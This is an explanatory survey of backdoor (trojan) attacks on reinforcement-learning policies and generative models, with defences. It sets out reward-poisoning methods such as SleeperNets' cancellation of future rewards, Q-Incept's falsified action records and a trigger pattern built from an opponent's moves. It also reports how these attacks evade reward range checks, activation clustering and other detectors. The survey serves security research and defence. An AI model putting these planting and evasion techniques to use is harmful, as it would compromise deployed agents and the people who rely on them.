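# Backdoor attacks on reinforcement-learning agents and deep generative models

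## What a backdoor is, and how policies and generators differ from classifiers

A backdoor, which some papers call a trojan, is behaviour that somebody plants in a machine-learning model and that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Later they asked whether attackers could also plant them in the policies that control robots and game-playing agents, and in models that generate images and text. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay a cloud company to do it, download a finished model and adapt it, or collect data from strangers. Each of these routes gives an outsider a chance to plant a backdoor that ordinary testing will miss.

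The standard example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added one or more bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed its label to a digit they chose. They then trained an ordinary network on the original and altered images together. That corner is dark in every normal MNIST image, so no clean digit could trigger the backdoor by accident. In the simplest version, a single bright pixel was meant to make the network classify one particular digit as another, and they tested all 90 pairings. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the altered images, and for some pairings it was lower. On digits with the added pixel, the network failed to output the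 attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

The bright pixel is the *trigger*, the pattern that activates the backdoor. The wrong digit is the *target behaviour*, which is what the attacker wants the model to do when triggered. *Clean performance* is how well the model does its ordinary task when no trigger is present. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered trials that produce the target behaviour, which is at least 99.91% in this example.

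Papers compute the attack success rate in different ways. If the attacker has a target class, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses the share of triggered images classified as that target. If the attacker only wants a wrong answer, it uses 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs). One of the paper's traffic-sign models, 85% accurate on clean signs, scores 99.2% by this formula. But a model with the same clean accuracy that guessed randomly among the three sign classes whenever the trigger appeared would score about 61%, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

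The *poisoning rate* is the share of training samples that the attacker alters. It is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of the whole training set or of one class. Gu and colleagues report success with stamped images at 10% of the training set, or about 6,000 images for MNIST's 60,000. A higher share made the backdoor more reliable but increased the error on clean images. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, could not implant a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier when they poisoned 10% or less of the *target class*, which is a smaller share of the whole dataset. For models that process program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports 100% attack success at a poisoning rate of 1%.

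Gu and colleagues moved from digits, a toy problem, to a detector for US road signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detector classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network without the backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence, but it suggests that a trigger pasted digitally into training images can work as a physical object in the street.

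The backdoor also survived some retraining. After its final layers were retrained on clean Swedish signs, the backdoored network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. In a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

### Two attacks that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial example also makes a model err on an altered input, but the model was trained honestly, and the attacker only looks for a small change to the input that causes a mistake. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish the two by noting that a single backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images, while an adversarial change works only on the image it was made for. This holds only roughly, since some "universal" perturbations fool a network on many images. The attacker's access is a more dependable test. Someone planting a backdoor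 must be able to change the training data, the training process or the weights, and can in return choose any convenient trigger.

The distinction between a planted backdoor and an accidental flaw is not always clear. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from clean data. For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise them, and an attacker could exploit that much as they would a planted backdoor.

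Backdoors also differ from poisoning that merely degrades a model. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) calls such degradation an availability violation, in which a self-driving car never learns to drive properly. A backdoor is an integrity violation, because the car drives well except when the trigger appears, and so passes the acceptance test that a degraded model fails. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls adversarial examples "evasion". According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy separates evasion from poisoning and adds supply-chain attacks for generative models.

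### Policies: no labels, and actions with consequences

Reinforcement learning trains an *agent*, a program that takes actions, by letting it try different actions and scoring the results. For example, the agent might drive a car that is stopped at a red light. The *state* is the actual situation, in which the car is at the line, the light is red, and two seconds remain until green. The *observation* is what the car's sensors report about the state, and it can differ from the state itself. Each second, the agent takes an *action*, either wait or go, and receives a numerical *reward*. Suppose the reward is −1 for waiting, +10 for crossing on green, and −100 for crossing on red, and that crossing ends the episode.

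A car that waits for green collects −1, −1 and +10. Its *return* is the sum of these rewards, with later ones usually shrunk by a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. The *policy* is the function the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes, here "wait on red, go on green". The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. We can compute it backwards from the green light, where it is 10, to −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 one second earlier and −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 at the start. The Bellman equation is the general form of this recursion, in which a state's value is the expected reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Real driving has too many states to list, so a neural network approximates the policy or the values.

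Suppose an attacker wants the car to run the red light whenever a yellow sticker hangs on the signal. An attacker could change a classifier's training labels, but the car learns only from rewards, so the attacker adds stickers to some training scenes and rewards the car for going. This is *reward poisoning*. The reward must exceed 6.2, not just the −1 for waiting one more second, because the car learns by comparing the reward for going with the whole return that waiting eventually brings. TrojDRL, an early attack on game-playing agents, altered observations and rewards in a similar way.

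An agent's action changes the state and therefore everything the agent observes afterwards, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture it receives. During training, a poisoned step therefore also changes which scenes come next. After deployment, a single triggered action may put the car in a situation it rarely met in training, where its normal behaviour is unreliable even once the sticker is out of view. Small errors can also add up. Steering ten centimetres too far to the left matters little once, but doing so for twenty steps puts the car two metres off its line.

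No single success rate fully measures a backdoor attack on a reinforcement-learning agent. One can count the triggered steps at which the agent takes the target action, or measure how much return it loses over an episode. These measures can disagree, because an agent may lose almost no return despite taking the target action at every triggered step, or may crash after taking it once.

The trigger can also be an ordinary part of the scene. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that drives incorrectly only when it meets a yellow car. They classify this as targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor because the attacker need not alter anything after deployment. The distinction is weak, since an attacker could arrange for a yellow car to drive past. Other researchers call a trigger *in-distribution* if the environment can produce it without anyone tampering with the sensor signal.

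### Generators: open-ended outputs, and inputs that nobody chose

A generator produces data instead of classifying it. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network turns a list of random numbers, the *latent* input *z*, into an image, while a second network learns to tell such images from real ones. The two train against each other. After training, the user keeps only the first network, which makes a new image from each new *z*.

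A *diffusion model* reaches its picture in many small steps. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out the standard version. The forward process takes a training image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε, more of it at each step *t*:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from near 1 towards 0. When it is 0.25, each pixel in the mixture is half its original value plus about 0.87 times the noise, and by the last step only noise remains. The network receives x_t and *t* and learns to predict ε. Its training loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. Training needs no human labels, because the program that adds the noise already has the correct answer stored. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats, often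 for about a thousand steps. Text-to-image models also feed the words of a prompt into the network to steer this reverse process.

An attacker targeting a ten-digit classifier has nine wrong answers to choose from. An image generator can output any image, so the target behaviour might be one exact picture, any picture of a certain subject, or a change of style. Clean performance is judged by the quality and variety of the images, and the attack success rate depends on how close to the target an output must be to count as a success.

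Some generators take random noise as input. In ordinary use, the program draws new noise each time and the user never sees it. A trigger in the noise is therefore useful only to an attacker who can alter the noise, for instance by controlling the program that runs the model. BadDiffusion, an attack on image generators, puts its trigger in the noise. Prompts, by contrast, come from the user, who might paste in a trigger without knowing it.

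Planting the backdoor can also require more than relabelling pictures. Truong and colleagues describe attackers who manipulate both the training data and the training objective, and changing the objective requires access to the training code. Like policies, language models produce outputs that affect their later inputs, because each piece of text they generate becomes part of the next input.

### Who can plant a backdoor

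A *threat model* specifies what the attacker can see and change, before and after deployment. Two papers may report the same attack success rate but assume very different attackers.

| Attacker | Can alter | Cannot alter |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some training samples, with their labels, captions or recorded demonstrations | The training procedure and the finished model |
| Simulator supplier | What the agent observes in training, its rewards, and how the simulated world responds | The learning code and the finished policy |
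| Model supplier | Every weight of a pre-trained model, up to the handover | The user's later retraining and private tests |
| Trainer | Data, rewards, learning settings and, if need be, individual weights by hand | The architecture that the customer ordered and the customer's held-out test data |
| Opponent | Its own moves in an environment that it shares with the agent | The agent's code, weights and reward rule |

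Chen and colleagues assume the attacker is a data supplier, such as a dishonest crowdworker, while Gu and colleagues assume a trainer or a model supplier. The rows on simulators and opponents are based on the capabilities that Demontis and colleagues list for attackers in reinforcement learning, who may change the environment, interfere with sensors, or introduce their own agent. Liu and colleagues sensibly argue that an attack paper should assume a weak attacker, to show that even slight access is dangerous, while a defence paper should assume a strong one.

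Once an attacker has planted a backdoor, someone must still present the trigger. This may take only a sticker on a sign, or it may require breaking into a camera feed. An agent's opponent can sometimes present the trigger by moving in a certain way.

### Defences built for classifiers

Neural Cleanse searches a finished model for its trigger. Wang and colleagues reason that if a small patch makes the model label every picture A, then an unusually small change is enough to turn arbitrary pictures into A. For each class *y*, the defender takes clean images *x* and looks for a mask *m* (which pixels to overwrite) and a pattern Δ (what to put there) that minimise ℓ(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ|m|. The first term penalises images that are not classified as *y*, and the second penalises large masks. A class counts as infected if its smallest mask is far smaller than the others'. The method flagged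 all six backdoored models in their tests and none of the clean ones, although in a face recogniser with 1,283 identities it also flagged 23 uninfected classes. The recovered trigger can differ from the original, and in one model it was less than a tenth of the size. Later work calls this search *trigger inversion*, and Reese and colleagues judge it "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds. The search has to be repeated for every class, which took 5.2 hours for the face recogniser at 14.6 seconds a class, or 1.3 hours with a faster variant. An image generator or a policy with continuous steering has no list of classes to search.

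Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without finding it first. In the BadNets sign detector, some neurons fired only when the trigger was present, so Liu and colleagues run clean inputs through the suspect network, delete the least active neurons in a late layer until accuracy begins to fall, and then retrain briefly on clean data. Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. Liu and colleagues showed this with an attack that puts the backdoor in neurons that also process clean inputs and leaves inactive decoy neurons for the defender to delete. Retraining alone often fails even against the basic attack, because it does not correct neurons that clean inputs never activate. Combining the two cut attack success from 100% to 0% on a face recogniser and from 77% to 2% on a spoken-digit recogniser, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Against the untargeted traffic-sign attack,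 success fell only from 99% to 29%. All of these networks were convolutional, and Wang and colleagues saw accuracy fall quickly when they applied fine-pruning to their own traffic-sign model. The method needs no list of classes, which should make it easier to adapt to policies and generators, but it needs clean data that cover the model's full range of normal behaviour.

Defences that inspect activations look for the poisoned samples themselves. Chen and colleagues train a network on the suspect data, record the activity of its last hidden layer for every sample, and split the samples of each class into two clusters. A stamped stop sign labelled "speed limit" still activates stop-sign features, so it lands in a different cluster from the real speed-limit signs. To test whether a cluster is poisoned, they retrain without it and check whether the new model assigns its samples to another class.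 On MNIST this separated poisoned from clean samples with nearly 100% accuracy, against 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. A related method from Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, finds poisoned samples by a singular value decomposition of similar internal representations. Both methods need the poisoned samples to have distinctive activations, which an attacker can try to prevent. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found that the spectral method caught no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even when given the poisoned class and allowed to flag 135 images to catch 100. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes similar trouble with a single-pixel trigger on small colour photographs. Activation clustering also requires the training set, which someone who downloads a finished model seldom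 has, and it sorts samples by label before comparing them, a step with no direct counterpart in an agent's record of observations, actions and rewards.

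## Simulator experiments in which the attacker alters observations and rewards

In *TrojDRL*, the attacker stamps a patch on some of the frames from which an agent learns to play Atari video games and alters the corresponding rewards. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) call this the first training-time backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent the policy. The attacker sits between the game and the agent and can change the frames, the rewards and, in some versions, the actions, but not the network's architecture or the learning algorithm. The trigger is a 3×3 patch of a single visible shade in the upper left corner of the newest frame.

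In the *targeted* version, the attacker wants the agent to take one particular action whenever the patch is visible. In a stamped frame, that action earns +1 and any other action earns −1. The penalty matters because Kiourti and colleagues used an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the value of each state. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat an action that did better than the critic's estimate. If every action in a stamped frame earned +1, the critic's estimate for those frames would rise and no action would stand out.

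The *untargeted* version uses this effect on purpose. The attacker substitutes a random action in each stamped frame and sets the reward to +1 whichever action it is, so the agent learns to act more or less at random when the patch appears.

The targeted attack has a strong and a weak form. A strong attacker forces the agent to take the target action in half of the stamped frames and some other action in the rest, so that the training data contain plenty of both. A weak attacker leaves the actions unchanged and sets the reward to +1 or −1 depending on which action the agent takes. A dishonest training service could carry out the strong attack, and the supplier of a tampered simulator the weak one.

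Kiourti and colleagues stamped a patch on as few as 20,000 of 80 million training frames (0.025%). This is a far smaller share than in BadNets, although the number of altered samples is larger. Untargeted attacks and attacks with smaller patches needed more altered frames. For example, the untargeted attack on the game Crazy Climber needed 80,000.

Across six games, the targeted agents took the target action in 99% to 100% of frames with the patch, and without it they played about as well as ordinary agents. To measure the damage, Kiourti and colleagues kept the patch on the screen until the agent lost a life and counted the frames. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the backdoored agents lasted 20 to 26 frames on average. An ordinary agent lasted 723 frames with the same patch on the screen, so the patch alone does not explain the early failures. About 20 frames pass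 between paddle bounces, so a triggered agent typically misses the next ball. The untargeted agent failed as quickly as the targeted ones. Because the patch stayed on the screen throughout, the test does not show what a single triggered frame would do.

### Did the classifier defences fail?

Kiourti and colleagues conclude that defences built for classifiers are not effective against their attack, but their evidence is mixed. Activation clustering did not find the poisoned frames when they tried it on a targeted Breakout agent. When 0.025% of frames were poisoned, there were too few to form their own cluster. Even after they raised the share to 10%, splitting the frames into two clusters grouped the poisoned ones with clean ones. The method assumes that a clean model gives each answer for one reason, but the Breakout agent seemed to choose the target action for two reasons even in clean play.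 Splitting the frames into three clusters did isolate the poisoned ones, but a defender would not have known to choose three.

They did not run the spectral-signature method, arguing that its last step, retraining after removing suspect samples, has no obvious equivalent for an agent. Returning to the environment may bring in new poisoned frames, and retraining the agent as a classifier on the remaining frames would require correct labels that nobody has.

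Neural Cleanse did better. On the targeted Breakout agent, it recovered a patch close to the real one, and Kiourti and colleagues concede that a defender could fairly claim to have found the trigger. It failed on the untargeted agent, producing a different pattern for each of the game's four actions. This is expected because the method looks for a trigger that leads to one particular output. Trigger inversion therefore worked against a targeted attack on an agent with few actions, and the claim that classifier defences failed holds only for the other cases.

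### An agent that learns to lose

In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) trained an agent on two complete versions of a game, one clean and one poisoned, whereas in TrojDRL the trigger comes and goes during training. Their agent plays Atari Boxing using numbers from the console's memory, such as the clock, the scores and the boxers' positions, rather than an image. The trigger adds 100 to these numbers, wrapping around at 256, and the attacker multiplies every reward by −1 while the trigger is active. The agent trained on ten copies of the game in parallel, two of them poisoned.

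Karra and colleagues defined success in advance as an average score above 50 in clean games and below −50 in triggered games. The agent reached both thresholds after about 21.5 million frames. In a final test over 100 games, it averaged 52.22 with clean observations and −62.69 with triggered ones.

Because the attacker reverses every reward, losing is the best strategy throughout the poisoned copies. The attacker therefore does not have to outweigh the rewards of ordinary play, which was a difficulty in the next experiments. But the attacker poisons a fifth of the training environments, a much larger share than in TrojDRL. Karra and colleagues also trained only one such agent and do not report how an ordinary agent plays when its inputs are shifted by 100, so some of the loss may come from the shifted inputs and not from the backdoor.

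### Why a fixed bonus can fail

As with the car at the red light, a reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for anything else may be too small to outweigh later rewards. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent is in a state with the trigger. The target action earns 1 and leads to a state worth 0, perhaps because it ends the game. Another action earns −1 and leads to a state worth 10. The values of the two actions are:

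target action: 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

other action: −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

An agent that maximises its return will take the other action and ignore the trigger. The attacker could use larger rewards and penalties, and in this state +5 and −5 would be just enough. But a state where the other action leads to something worth 100 would need almost +50 and −50.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove in *SleeperNets* that no fixed pair of rewards, +c and −c, works for every task. For any c and any poisoning rate, they construct a task in which the agent still does better by ignoring the trigger, provided the discount factor is high enough.

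In their second counterexample, the attack harms the agent's clean performance, which makes the attack easier to notice. The agent can reach its goal by a fast or a slow route, and the fast one is better. At each step, the attacker inserts the trigger with probability β, the poisoning rate, and an agent that has learned the backdoor then collects a bonus. The slow route offers one more chance of a bonus, so the agent comes to prefer it when the discount factor γ is greater than 1 − β, which is 0.995 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

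Such failures are less likely in games where a single action has few consequences. In Breakout, the player can often stand still for several frames without penalty, so a small bonus is enough to make standing still attractive. This helps explain why TrojDRL worked so well there.

### SleeperNets: cancelling the future

TrojDRL is an *inner-loop* attack, in which the attacker intervenes during the episode and decides at each step whether to insert the trigger and what reward to give. In an *outer-loop* attack, the attacker edits the record after the episode ends and before the learning algorithm uses it, and so can see what followed each action. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the two require the same access, since in both the attacker has broken into the machine on which the agent trains. *BAFFLE* (2022) notes that attacks on agents that learn by live interaction often assume this kind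 of access.

SleeperNets uses the record to remove the future from the agent's calculation. Call the target action a⁺, the next state s′ and its value V(s′). In a state with the trigger, the attacker replaces the reward for action a with

r = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

where the first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is its reward plus γV(s′), so the two future terms cancel and only the 1 or the 0 remains. In the example above, the target action is still worth 1. The reward for the other action becomes 0 − 9.9, and the 9.9 that it brings later cancels this exactly, so it is worth 0. The agent now prefers the target action however good the alternative would have been.

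This creates a problem one step earlier. Suppose a state is worth 9 without the trigger but only 1 with it, because the attacker has cancelled its future rewards. An agent's action in the preceding clean state would sometimes lead to a state worth 1, so the agent might learn to avoid a good route. SleeperNets therefore also changes the reward for the step before the trigger, subtracting the discounted value of the triggered state and adding that of the same state without the trigger. With γ = 0.99, it subtracts 0.99 and adds 8.91, which raises the reward for that step by 7.92 and keeps the preceding state's value unchanged.

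Rathbun and colleagues prove two results about this altered task. First, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there, which is at most 1, so a policy is optimal in triggered states only if it always takes the target action. Second, every policy has the same value in every clean state as it had in the original task. After the correction, the terms for triggered states drop out, leaving the original Bellman equation, which has only one solution. If there were two, the difference between them in any state would be γ times an average of the differences in the states that follow. The largest difference would then be no more than γ times itself, which is possible only if it is zero. A policy that is optimal in the altered task therefore solves the original task and also takes the target action whenever the trigger appears.

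The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally, that each triggered state corresponds to exactly one clean state, and that the attacker knows the value of every state under the current policy. It also describes the best possible policy, which a neural network trained for a limited time may not reach. In practice the attacker estimates V(s′) by adding up the discounted rewards in the rest of the recorded episode. The attacker also sets c, which scales the bonus, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1 in the experiments and determines how much of the future reward the attacker cancels.

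Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets in six simulated environments: the Atari games Breakout and Q*bert, the video game Car Racing, a simple driving task (Highway Merge), a task of steering a robot around obstacles (Safety Car), and bitcoin trading on historical prices (Trade BTC). They measured the attack success rate as the probability of the target action when they added the trigger to every observation of a clean episode. It averaged 100% over three training runs in each environment, and the clean return was at least 96.5% of an ordinary agent's. The version of TrojDRL that doesn't alter actions had success rates between 57.2% and 99.8%. In Car Racing its success rate was 73.0%, but the agent's clean return fell to 26.6% of normal.

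The poisoning rates were between 0.005% and 0.5%, and lower when the attacker stopped poisoning each time the success rate reached 100%. Some of the triggers would be hard to use outside a simulator. In the trading task, the trigger is an extra input that is 1 in poisoned states and 0 otherwise. Rathbun and colleagues used this input instead of altering a price because a changed price might make the target action, betting everything against bitcoin, a sensible trade.

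Cancelling the future return clearly matters in some environments. In Car Racing, with the larger of two bonuses, the success rate rose from 22.3% without cancellation to 100% with full cancellation. In Breakout it was 100% either way. In Highway Merge, the attack without cancellation also reached 100% if the bonus was large enough, and it outperformed TrojDRL at the same bonus. That advantage must come from the other parts of the method, the outer loop and the correction to the preceding reward.

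### Rewards that stay within the natural range

Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in SleeperNets, which is that the rewards it inserts can be as large as the future return they have to cancel. In Q*bert, ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced values as high as 6 and as low as −5 when their rewards were unrestricted. A defender could flag every reward outside the natural range, with no false alarms. Many training programs routinely clip or rescale rewards, which would defeat the attack even without a deliberate defense.

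*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) shows that no attack of the earlier kind can get around this in general. In the paper's example, one action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, which is worth 99 at a discount factor of 0.99. The target action ends the episode, so if rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can make it worth at most 1, which is too little for the agent to prefer it. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often does not help either, because the extra experience does not raise the action's value.

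Their own attack, Q-Incept, falsifies the record of what the agent did. After an episode, the attacker finds steps where the agent made a good move, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action, but leaves the good outcome that followed unchanged. In the earlier example, the record would show the target action leading to the state worth 10. With a reward of 1, the target action would have a value of 1 + 9.9 = 10.9, compared with 8.9 for the other action, and both rewards would stay within the range from −1 to 1.

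The attacker finds good moves by training a separate network on the agent's own records to estimate the value of each action, then comparing the action taken with what the policy would achieve on average. If a non-target action turned out badly, the attacker adds the trigger and leaves the action unchanged, so that non-target actions look bad when the trigger is present. The attacker then sets the reward to the highest value seen so far if the action is the target action, and to the lowest if it is any other.

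Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this attack, the target action is always best in triggered states and the best policy in clean states is unchanged. In that version, the environment itself responds to the target action as though the agent had made the best move. The real attack only edits records and relies on estimated values, so the proof does not cover it directly. The table gives its success rates, averaged over five training runs, when every attack must keep its rewards within the range observed so far.

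| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 (defending a computer network) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

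SleeperNets' success rate in Highway Merge drops from 100% to 1.5%, even though the attacker now poisons 10% of the steps instead of 0.5%. Its earlier success depended on rewards that a simple range check would have detected. Most of Q-Incept's advantage in CAGE-2 comes from relabelling actions. When Rathbun and colleagues left out that step, the success rate stayed below 5%.

Q-Incept's results in the two hardest environments varied widely between training runs, and in CAGE-2 its success rate fell to 30.6% when the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the steps instead of 1%. Highway Merge allows only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger, and a crash ends the episode at once. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designing an environment this way might offer some protection. Unlike earlier attacks on rewards, Q-Incept makes the recorded actions differ from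 what the agent did, so a user who kept a separate, secure log of the actions could compare the two records.

### Choosing the moment, the reward and the trigger

Other attacks keep the basic method and optimise one part of it. BadRL optimises the timing. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), it ranks the training states by importance and poisons only the highest-ranked, which reduces the number of poisoned samples. According to the *SleeperNets* paper, BadRL uses a pre-trained network to find the states in which the target action would do the most harm. Training this network requires full access to the victim's environment, which the attacker is unlikely to have if the environment is proprietary. BadRL can also optimise the trigger pattern, but this requires access to the gradients of the victim's policy.

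The only success rates for BadRL in that paper are for a reduced version with a hand-made trigger, which scored 99.3% in Breakout, 47.2% in Q*bert and 0.2% in Highway Merge. These results do not show how well the full attack would have done, but they do show that picking the most harmful moments is not enough when the reward is fixed. It may also make the task harder, since the agent has most to lose by obeying at those moments.

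*UNIDOOR* (2025) reports that a larger backdoor reward makes the target behaviour more reliable but worsens performance on the ordinary task. The attack therefore adjusts the reward during training, so the attacker does not have to find a good value for each task through expert knowledge or trial and error. It also overwrites some of the agent's actions. This matters when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, because an agent exploring at random will rarely choose the exact angle the attacker wants and so will rarely receive the backdoor reward. The tests covered 11 tasks, 53 backdoor designs and three learning algorithms, and some involved several agents or several backdoors at once.

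Many agents receive a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and *TooBadRL* (2025) optimises which of these numbers to change, what values to give them, and when in training to insert the trigger. With PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, it reports success rates of up to 99.94% in Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), 98.33% in Hopper (a one-legged robot), 97.96% in BipedalWalker and 97.11% in Pendulum. Without the trigger, performance stayed close to that of ordinary agents. However, these are the best results in each environment, so they are weaker evidence of how well a typical attempt would work, and an attacker would need control over a robot's sensors to set its joint readings to chosen values.

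These three attacks address different obstacles, and an attacker could combine them. For example, Rathbun and colleagues expect that optimised triggers would let SleeperNets succeed with even less poisoning. But each refinement tends to require more access to the environment, the policy's gradients or the agent's actions.

### How common training techniques affect the attacks

Nearly all of these experiments used plain versions of the learning algorithms. In practice, agents often include techniques to preserve *plasticity*, a network's ability to keep learning. An agent's data change as its behaviour changes, and after long training its network can become less able to adapt. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how seven of these techniques affect backdoors planted with TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR on nine simulated control tasks.

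The study covers 14,664 cases. Of these, 9,024 test a single technique or none, and 5,640 test five combinations of techniques. Runs that differ only in their random seed count as separate cases, so the number of distinct set-ups is a third of the total. In half of the cases, the attacker plants the backdoor while the agent learns from scratch. In the other half, the attacker downloads a trained agent, plants the backdoor by training it further and republishes it.

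When the agent learned from scratch, the techniques made little difference to attack success. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, had the largest effect, a reduction of 8.84%. The effects were greater when the attacker started from an already trained agent. Weight clipping, which keeps every weight within fixed limits, reduced attack success by 17.46% on average, and spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, reduced it by 11.78%. Ma and colleagues found that backdoors rely on a small number of unusually large weights, which would explain why clipping disrupts them.

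Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) was the only technique that made backdoors more effective. It steers training towards weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. On the robot tasks, with a finished agent, SAM raised the average attack success rate from 0.178 to 0.326 and the score for clean performance from 0.745 to 0.814. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how SAM responds to the sharp changes in the loss that a backdoor produces. In their account, SAM amplifies the training signal for the backdoor, which then settles in a region where later updates do not easily remove it.

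SAM was the only single technique that helped the attacker, but combinations of techniques also tended to strengthen backdoors. On the same robot tasks, combinations raised attack success to as much as 0.418 and clean performance to 0.915. The results for combinations matter more in practice, since developers increasingly use several techniques together. The other six techniques are poor defences, because most of them reduced attack success in finished agents only modestly, and weight clipping lowered clean performance by even more, 20.19% on average.

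The baseline of 0.178 is an average over four attacks and many backdoor designs, on robot tasks with continuous movements where the attacker can only retrain a finished agent. The rates near 100% in the papers that introduced these attacks come mostly from attackers who were present throughout training, and often from the best of several settings.

Ma and colleagues also found that backdoor attacks increased the range of sharpness values by 635%, and they propose using abnormal sharpness to detect backdoors. Sharpness measures how abruptly the loss changes around the current weights. SAM is designed to reduce sharpness, so it might weaken this signal in the same agents whose backdoors it strengthens.

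## Simulator experiments in which the attacker has less access

In the experiments so far, the attacker could rewrite observations and rewards while the agent trained. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, object that anyone with that much access would not need a backdoor. This is a little overstated, because an attacker may lose access once training ends, whereas a backdoor keeps working. But few outsiders could get that much access to someone else's training run, and researchers have designed attacks that need less. Some of these make the backdoor easier to plant, others make it easier to trigger, and only the attack that Liu and colleagues propose clearly does both.

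### An opponent's moves as the trigger

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) trained agents for two-player games to start losing once their opponent had stood still for a moment. The attacker trains the victim's policy, either as a contractor or as the publisher of a ready-made policy, and so fully controls how the backdoor is planted. After delivery, the attacker can only play against the victim. The trigger reaches the victim through its normal observations, much as a driver can change what a self-driving car sees by pulling in front of it.

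The pause is shorter than the time it takes to lose, so the victim has to remember that it saw the trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Its memory fades, so they also wanted the victim to lose quickly. Doing nothing is not always the fastest way to lose. In a race between two four-legged robots, for example, a motionless loser blocks the winner's path. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to lose by reversing the sign of its rewards and subtracting a constant for every step of the game. It lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing.

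They then wrote a program that plays to win until it meets the trigger, then switches to the losing policy. To hide the switch from a user who read the code, they recorded the program's games and trained the LSTM to imitate its play. The recordings left out the variable that marked the trigger, so the network had to learn to recognise the pause from its observations. Because imitation uses no rewards, the attacker does not have to find a bonus large enough to outweigh the return from ordinary play.

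The table shows how often the victim won and lost over 1,000 games with and without the trigger. The remaining games were ties.

| Game | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Race between humanoid robots | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| Blocking a runner (humanoids) | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
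| Sumo wrestling (humanoids) | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

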